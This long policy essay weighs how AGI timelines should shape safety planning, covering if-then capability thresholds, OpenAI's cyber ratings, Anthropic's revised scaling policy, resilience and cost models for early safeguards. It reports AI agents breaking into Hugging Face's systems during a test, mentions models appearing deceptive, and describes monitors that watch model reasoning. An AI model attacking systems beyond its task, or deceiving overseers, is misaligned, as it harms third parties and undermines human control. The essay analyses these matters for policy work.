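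If AGI arrived in 2045, the main loss from the shorter plans would be a small amount of wasted effort. Many of Google DeepMind's measures would already have made ordinary AI systems safer, although methods designed for today's models might not suit their replacements. Europe's preparedness report would be badly out of date but could be replaced. Šucha's period would have ended 15 years before AGI arrived. The UN convention is the only one of these plans that would do better with AGI in 2045 than in 2028, because governments would have time to negotiate it. It would do better only if they had not written today's ideas about AI into rules they could no longer change.

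## Plans tied to measured capabilities or to no date

Planners can avoid relying on an arrival date for AGI in two ways. They can agree on a capability trigger, which puts a safeguard into effect once tests show that AI has a certain ability. Or they can choose measures that should help whether AGI arrives in 2028, in 2045 or never.

### If-then commitments

A capability trigger is usually an if-then commitment. If an AI model has a given ability, its developer must delay the model until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

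His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. He sets the threshold at a model that can advise a malicious person with no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. The developer could release such a model only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from getting this advice, and would have to store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that could not do both should not release the model or even keep it.

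In the ideal test, volunteers would try to make and release a real weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run it. Researchers could instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests are much simpler, such as sets of biology questions. A model that fails questions easier than the real task probably lacks the dangerous ability, but passing them doesn't show that a model has it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards taking effect when a model seems close to the threshold.

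Tying commitments to measured capabilities is attractive mainly because people don't have to agree about timing. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year will expect the commitment to bring in safeguards soon, while someone who expects it in 2060 will expect to pay for little more than regular tests. But developers still need forecasts, because they have to start building a safeguard early enough for it to be working when a model reaches the threshold. Karnofsky describes a company that predicts how many years it has before its models reach the threshold, then staffs its security team to be ready in time.

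Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long. He hoped companies would try out the tests and safeguards first, and governments would then turn the practical ones into regulation, possibly from about 2026. Until then, a company could reserve the right to drop its commitments if a competitor without similar ones came close to building a more capable model. He also thought the approach was unsuitable for harms that build up through many small incidents.

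### From High to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI's rules require safeguards during the development of such a model and call for halting development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

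OpenAI first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026. It also began piloting "trusted access" for cybersecurity work, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It applied Karnofsky's buffer by acting before it was certain. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security standards, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and had automated monitors check its reasoning wherever it worked as an agent.

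On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the host computer. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, but at first limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Other defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors, which it warned would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

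According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Just under seven months passed between the first model rated High and the first rated Critical. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its filters with each release. It had much less warning about Astra, because the final rating came only 25 days after it announced that it could not rule out Critical. A company can restrict access to its own model in 25 days, but a government that started at the announcement could not pass a law or train inspectors in that time. Even seven months would be too short to prepare the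 monitoring equipment described in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

Eight weeks after the Astra rating, OpenAI was selling a second model rated Critical, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. Help Net Security reports that Terra costs half as much as its predecessor and has the protections built for Astra. Karnofsky had expected dangerous abilities to become cheaper and so spread to more developers. OpenAI's rules cover its own cheap models but would not bind another company that built a cheap model with dangerous abilities.

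### Saturated tests and late safeguards

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model could do, and OpenAI was also concerned that Astra had seen some of the material in training. The company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and also relied on expert assessments. METR has reached a similar limit in measuring time horizons. If developers need a new test for each generation of models, they can't easily tell how far a model is from a threshold and have to guess at the buffer.

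Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic has responded by adding safeguards when in doubt, which is a sensible precaution but gives other companies and governments little reason to do the same.

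A model can also cross a threshold before its developer is ready. When OpenAI announced in August that Astra might be Critical, much of the company's internal work on the model did not yet meet the security standard that OpenAI now required. Eleven days later, a significant share of that work was still on hold.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also showed that the trigger had produced safeguards for customers' use of OpenAI's models without fully covering OpenAI's own use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised Hugging Face's systems. Astra took no part, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model as Critical, so the attack came from models below the top threshold. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied its monitoring to every internal run that used tools.

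The incident also makes it hard to tell how much effect the Critical threshold had by itself. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks to strengthen its research systems, and doubts about Astra added to the urgency. It has since extended its safety reviews. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one review before a model can move from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI also now trains its leading models without live internet access.

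*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises a more general objection, that conditions which sound alarming years ahead may lose their force if models approach them gradually and people get used to each step. It describes commitments that a cautious person might have made in 2020, such as pausing if AI appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims, and argues that models have now met or nearly met all of the conditions. No company had made these commitments, so none has broken them.

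### Anthropic's rewritten pledge

Developers can also rewrite their own triggers. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Karnofsky led the rewrite for version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the implied pledge to pause.

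The old pledge had an exception, although it sounded unconditional. A footnote in the earlier policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade others of the danger, and American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead of safety rules. The company also could not build the strongest safeguards on its own. It cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible". It also argues that less careful developers could take the lead if it stopped while others continued. The old policy had also given it a reason not to declare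 that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could have forced a pause.

Anthropic is keeping its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what its competitors do. It now recommends many of the stronger measures to the whole industry but does not promise to adopt them on its own. It also publishes a nonbinding "roadmap" of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models.

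Under Anthropic's old policy, the threshold for AI research was a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely at the company. Reaching it would have obliged Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February version raised the threshold to a model that can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. At that point, according to Williams and Freund, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate uses a different baseline, but it suggests that the company may be close to the new threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July.

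In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that Anthropic has replaced hard barriers to release with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. Karnofsky replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy always allowed revision, including of its main commitments. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself.

A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a pledge to pause is not a commitment if the company can change it at any time. Anthropic employees had told this commenter more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected if-then commitments to work through regulation and had generally discussed escape clauses. His 2024 paper supports both claims, but that does not excuse what employees may have told people who relied on the pledge.

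Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably. They think it better to admit the limits than to keep a promise the company would not honour, but they worry that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Dario Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay. A company can therefore pause without having pledged to, but outsiders then have to rely on its leaders' judgement.

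Amodei also called for regulation that would block models at certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor the model's behaviour. If the thresholds applied to every developer, competition would be a weaker reason to rewrite them. OpenAI would use other tests alongside perplexity, which measures general ability and doesn't show whether a model can break into a bank or help someone make a weapon.

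### Resilience without a date

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They favour measures that help in many possible futures. Governments could collect reports of AI incidents, protect institutions that AI might weaken, such as the press, and write laws that regulators can adapt as evidence comes in. Defenders could repair vulnerable software and filter fraudulent emails. These defences work regardless of which AI model an attacker uses.

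None of these measures depends on an arrival date. An incident register would be useful even if AI improved slowly, and more so if it improved quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers would make society more fragile by concentrating power and creating single points of failure.

Critics object that resilience works by learning from failures, and that people may not get a second chance with superintelligence. There is also little sign that institutions will adapt in time. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, only 5% of the foreign policy experts surveyed expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. Resilience can still work if change comes only after a serious accident, provided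 the first one leaves people able to respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people would first have to put such a system in charge of something important, and that people usually do this slowly enough to test the system and limit what it can do.

The Hugging Face break-in weakens this reply. The agents attacked another company's systems during a test, even though nobody had put them in charge of anything. But the incident also supports the case for resilience, because OpenAI learned from it and changed how it isolates and monitors its models.

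### Testing a policy against many futures

Researchers at RAND have long worked on decisions under deep uncertainty, in which experts can't agree on the probabilities. In one of their methods, robust decision making, planners test each policy against many plausible futures instead of starting with the most likely one. They look for the futures in which the policy fails and change it so that it fails less badly. They also choose signs that would show when to revise it again.

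Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend treating forecasts of early AGI the way defence planners treat a possible crisis over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. Safety measures should depend on what AI can do, and help for workers can depend on observed job losses. Investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about when AGI will arrive.

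Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that planners should revise their assumptions, one of which is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it would grow from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in March 2026 to 80 hours, or two working weeks, around the end of the year. Planners may therefore need to revise their assumptions very soon. Sarma and colleagues also warn that yearly reviews would be too slow if AI's abilities change dramatically in the late 2020s.

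To illustrate the method, suppose a government wants independent auditors to examine dangerous models before release. A full audit office takes 18 months to set up and costs $100 million a year. A small office costs $10 million a year and can expand to full size in six months. The government could start full audits in January 2030, begin hiring only when a model reaches the dangerous level, or open the small office in January 2027 and expand it when a model reaches a lower warning level. Assume that a model reaches the warning level seven months before one reaches the dangerous level, about the gap between OpenAI's first High and Critical models.

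| Dangerous level reached | Full audits from January 2030 | Hiring starts at the dangerous level | Small office, expanded at the warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2028 | 18 months without audits | 18 months without audits | No gap; $15 million spent beforehand |
| July 2031 | No gap; $150 million spent beforehand | 18 months without audits | No gap; $45 million spent beforehand |
| July 2045 | No gap; $1.55 billion spent beforehand | 18 months without audits | No gap; $185 million spent beforehand |

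The costs exclude setting up and expanding the offices. The small office does best overall, so the planners would next look for futures in which it fails. If the warning came only two months ahead, models would go without full audits for four months. If it came 25 days ahead, the time OpenAI had between its first announcement about Astra and the final rating, the gap would be about five months. The planners could agree to expand the office early if the time between thresholds shrinks or if models saturate the warning test. They could also give the auditors power to delay a release until they are ready to audit it.

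## How much a policy schedule should depend on an assumed date

A government deciding when to start building a safeguard needs to know how likely AGI is to arrive in the years when the safeguard would be ready only if work had started early. It doesn't need to know which year AGI will arrive. If AGI arrives before those years, the safeguard will be too late whichever start the government chose, and if AGI arrives after them, the safeguard will be ready in either case.

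### The years a delay leaves uncovered

Besides a measure's lead time (from decision to working order), three quantities matter:

- The yearly cost is what people pay to keep the measure running before AGI arrives, including any useful products they delay or give up.
- The avoided loss is how much worse the arrival of AGI would be, on average, without the measure.
- The interval chance is the probability that AGI arrives in the years that a delay would leave uncovered.

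Suppose a measure takes four years to build and costs one unit a year to keep. If work starts at the end of 2026, the measure covers arrivals from 2031 onwards. If work starts at the end of 2032, it covers arrivals from 2037. The early start therefore costs six more units and covers the years from 2031 to 2036. (The cost of construction is about the same either way, apart from interest.) Starting now pays if

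interval chance × avoided loss > 6 units.

The avoided loss has to exceed 40 units if AGI has a 15% chance of arriving in those six years, and 120 units if the chance is 5%.

Forecasters with very different median dates can give the interval fairly similar chances. In an essay for Forethought, Ord divides Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast into presidential terms. Under that forecast, AI that matches top human experts has a 28% chance of arriving before 2029, 35% in the following term, 13% in the term after that, and 24% later. Ord himself puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The table spreads these chances evenly within each period. Its figure for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is based on the assumption that half of the panel's 20% chance by 2039 falls between 2031 and 2036.

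| Forecaster | Median date | Chance before 2031 | Chance from 2031 to 2036 | Avoided loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2030 | about 45% | about 30% | 20 units |
| Ord | 2038 | about 20% | about 25% | 24 units |
| Expert panel | about 2057 | under 10% | about 10% | 60 units |

The three medians span 27 years, but the loss needed to justify starting now varies only threefold across them. Estimates of how large the loss would be can easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

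An early forecast can also be a reason not to start a slow measure. On Kokotajlo's figures, a measure that takes four years has a 45% chance of coming too late even if work starts today. Someone certain that AGI will arrive by 2029 shouldn't start it, and would do better to spend the money on something that takes a year.

Suppose a measure would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point when AGI arrives, avoiding an expected loss of $100 billion. If the measure costs $100 million a year, starting early pays when the interval chance exceeds 0.6%, so all three forecasters would start now. At $10 billion a year, the interval chance would have to exceed 60%, so all three would wait. They disagree only if the measure costs between about $1.7 billion and $5 billion a year.

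Sarma and colleagues warn that supporters can justify any extra precaution by pointing to a large enough possible catastrophe. But the avoided loss includes only the part of the catastrophe that the measure would prevent, so an expensive measure that barely lowers the risk can fail the test even when the stakes are enormous. A government with a limited budget still has to choose the measures that lower the risk most.

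A government might also want to wait for better forecasts. Delaying by a year saves one unit but leaves one more year uncovered. If the avoided loss is 40 units, waiting makes sense while the chance of AGI in that year is below 2.5%. Ord doubts the uncertainty will clear up before AGI is nearly here, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. He compares ministers who pick the timeline they prefer to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because experts also find it credible that it won't.

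### How long laws and inspectorates take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, take effect later. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. For stand-alone systems, about half of the time between the proposal and the rules taking effect comes after the Act entered into force.

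Those rules were originally due in August 2026, but companies had no agreed technical standards to follow. In May 2023, the European Commission had asked two standards bodies to write the standards by August 2025, and they missed the deadline. A planner who allowed time only for passing the law would have left out the years spent writing standards.

Postponing the rules was much quicker. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and the EU fast-tracked it so it would take effect before the original start date, which it did by six days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also lists a second set of duties that was postponed from August 2027 to August 2028.

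New York's RAISE Act is narrower and has moved faster. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

Inspectorates vary even more in how long they take to start work. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned a class of nuclear missiles, in December 1987, and inspections began the following July. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention began more than four years after countries started signing it, partly because 65 of them had to ratify it first.

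| Measure | Starting point | In operation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty inspections | Signed December 1987 | July 1988 | 7 months |
| Postponement of the EU's high-risk rules | Proposed November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | AI Act proposed April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
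| Chemical weapons inspections | Open for signature January 1993 | June 1997 | 4 years 5 months |
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | AI Act proposed April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU rules for high-risk systems in products | AI Act proposed April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The treaty figures leave out the negotiations, which took about six years for the INF Treaty and more than a decade for the chemical weapons ban. Some of that time goes into working out how each side can check on the other. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), Ord recalls that the Cold War powers came up with sawing bombers in half and leaving the pieces visible to the other side's aircraft. He says people think of such methods only after working on a problem for a long time. The work needs a few specialists and no treaty, so governments can begin it long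 before they know whether they will need the result.

Shortening the lead time can help more than improving the forecast. If the four-year measure took only two years, a government that started at the end of 2026 would also have it in place for 2029 and 2030. Kokotajlo's forecast puts about 17% of its probability on those two years. A law that took seven years would be ready at the start of 2034, after the years that hold about two-thirds of his probability. Drafting legislation, writing standards and training inspectors before there is political agreement would help to shorten the lead time.

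### Measures that depend on the date

The assumed date matters most for measures that are slow to build and expensive to maintain, and little for those that are cheap or that a government can put in place after a reliable warning.

| Measure | Lead time | Cost of being early | Dependence on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on preparing for AGI | Months | Low, though it goes out of date | Very low |
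| Technical staff and incident reporting | A year or two | Low, and useful without AGI | Very low |
| Research on verification | Years | Low | Low |
| Trained inspectors and monitoring equipment | One to several years | Moderate | Moderate |
| Detailed rules for particular AI designs | Two to seven years | Compliance costs, and rules that may not fit later systems | High |
| International halt to training | Years of negotiation | Very high | Very high |

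RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) proposes the preparedness report and calls for it within six months, so that Europe has as much time as possible to act on it. The paper's range of dates for AGI is far too wide to fix a schedule, but it justifies six months' work by a small team.

Help for people who lose their jobs can wait for observed job losses, but Sarma and colleagues add that the systems that deliver it need years of legislative and administrative work. A government could therefore set up the payment system now and start payments when unemployment rises. This would be a poor plan only if AI replaced workers so widely that few new jobs were left to retrain for.

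### The case for extra weight on early dates

Early arrival of AI could deserve more attention than its probability alone would suggest. Cotton-Barratt (2015) makes this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, written for the Future of Humanity Institute. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on making it safe. He argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort, so an extra year of work adds more when less has already been done.

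Cotton-Barratt compares arrival within 20 years with arrival in the following 50. His first model multiplies three ratios: how likely early arrival is relative to late arrival, how relevant today's work would be to each, and how much more work the late problem would eventually receive. Using median estimates from the institute's researchers, the value of extra work on the early problem relative to the late one is

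0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

Early arrival was less than a quarter as likely, yet work on it was worth about three times as much.

Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work done today attracts more work later. The value of adding work to a problem then depends on how much it has received so far, and the researchers' median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. He built the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them.

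The researchers' estimates varied too much for either result to be precise. The first model gives 0.12 with their lowest figures throughout and 153 with their highest. The inputs have also changed since 2015, as early arrival now looks much more likely but is less neglected. Ord thinks specialists in AI safety already hedge strongly against early arrival and may be betting on it, whereas governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. The argument for giving early dates extra weight is therefore stronger for a ministry than for a research group that already plans around 2028.

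*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note, challenges the idea that early scenarios offer the most influence. It compares full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045. Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the surviving world is a good one, and that future is about 30% to 50% more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027, according to the note's two sets of estimates. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

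The note concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers can probably manage this and should concentrate on early scenarios. Funders should aim closer to 2035, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. People trying to improve the long-run future in other ways should tentatively aim at 2045. The values behind these conclusions are largely guesses, as the note acknowledges, but its division of labour is sensible even if the numbers are wrong. Funders who aim at 2035 can still spend now. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* is subtitled "why we should probably be spending more now", and researchers trained with today's money could be useful in either period.

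### What a wrong date can cost

People who name a year for AGI can lose credibility if it hasn't arrived by then. Ord observes that forecasters may mean the year as a median, but most listeners take it as the time when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027 because of the scenario named after that year. Cotton-Barratt saw the same danger but thought people could guard against it. One way is to announce the odds beforehand. In the example with a 15% chance of AGI arriving in the interval, the government should expect AGI not to arrive in the six years it pays to cover, and could say so at the start.

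That may not be enough if voters see six years of spending and no AGI. Suppose AGI has a 45% chance of arriving after 2036, and a backlash would leave the country with no safeguard in those years. Starting early adds protection in the 15% case but risks losing it in the 45% case. Even ignoring the cost of upkeep, it would do more harm than good if the chance of a backlash were above one in three. This is a strong reason to begin with measures that are useful without AGI, since they don't look like a mistake when the assumed date passes without it.

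Rules written early may also fit later technology poorly. The EU's 2021 AI Act proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during negotiations. Sarma and colleagues list other drawbacks of premature regulation, including compliance burdens that favour large companies, obstacles to open-source development and limits on using AI for defence. Such rules also discourage some research, but no one can measure how much.

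Those who favour an early start can reply that staff, testing facilities and legal powers remain useful when the technology changes, so a government can build them first and write detailed rules later. If it must write the rules first, the calculation can include the risk that they will be wrong. If an early measure has only a 50% chance of fitting the AI that arrives, the avoided loss has to exceed 80 units instead of 40.

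Planning for 2030 can also displace work that takes longer. Ord's examples include founding a research field, training students and writing a book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have much influence, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance of early AI.

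A reader of Forethought's essay replied that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if it comes early. This is true of much safety research and of training inspectors, but less so of plans that depend on today's leaders and companies. Ord points out that by 2035 China might have its own advanced chip industry, different companies might lead, and high unemployment could have changed what voters will accept.

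Finally, forecasting an early date for AGI can encourage companies to race toward it. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target because companies believed they would fall behind if they missed it. Forecasts of early AGI can attract money and talent in the same way. But the heads of AI companies already give dates of 2030 or earlier, so a government that plans for the same period probably adds little to this effect. If its plan did raise the chance of AGI before 2031 by one percentage point, taken from later years that the safeguard would have covered, the required loss in the example would rise from 40 units to 43. With an interval chance of 5%, it would rise from 120 to 150.

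### When policy changes the date

Governments can change the arrival date as well as try to guess it. Participants in a 2017 workshop of AI researchers and policy specialists noted that timelines depend on research, coordination and political events (Duettmann, 2017, *Artificial General Intelligence*). They worried that treating a date as fixed could make people fatalistic.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people should choose to launch it. He considers only the interests of people alive today. In his simplest model they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it succeeds and ends ageing. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone, their life expectancy rises as long as

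(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

That comparison is between launching now and never launching. If waiting makes the technology safer, the choice depends on how quickly the risk falls. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a yearly death rate of about 2.5%. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points. Bostrom finds that the best delay is longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly pointless.

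Bostrom's later model assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the system is and that developers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. He concludes that developers should choose a rule for deciding when to launch based on the test results, rather than set a date in advance. Under such a rule, they would usually launch within a year or two of AGI, but wait longer if the system keeps failing tests. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before full use, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

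Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of argument for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The results in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* do depend heavily on leaving out future generations. Bostrom cites his earlier work, which found that even very long delays could be best if those generations count and waiting lowers the risk of extinction. In a comment on the paper, he writes that he wouldn't claim its viewpoint is the correct one. His case for a rule that responds to evidence doesn't need that viewpoint, because someone who cares about future generations could use the same kind of rule and demand much better test results before launch.

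Once governments intervene, the original forecasts become hard to score. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows it down, and then a treaty halts training in 2029. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, the treaty may have worked, as its supporters will say, or the forecaster may have been wrong and the treaty unnecessary, as its critics will say.

Scoring only the cases in which nobody intervened would still be misleading, because governments are more likely to act when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and AGI arrives by 2030 only if progress is fast and nobody intervenes. Governments intervene in 80% of the fast cases and 20% of the slow ones. AGI then arrives by 2030 in only 20% of the cases without intervention. A forecaster who correctly gave fast progress a 50% chance would seem much too confident.

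Forecasters can reduce this problem by saying in advance what would count as an intervention and giving separate dates with and without it. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts for another reason. An official told only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. Forecasters can also predict measurable steps, such as the length of the tasks AI will be able to complete six months from now, so that others can score the predictions before a treaty takes effect.
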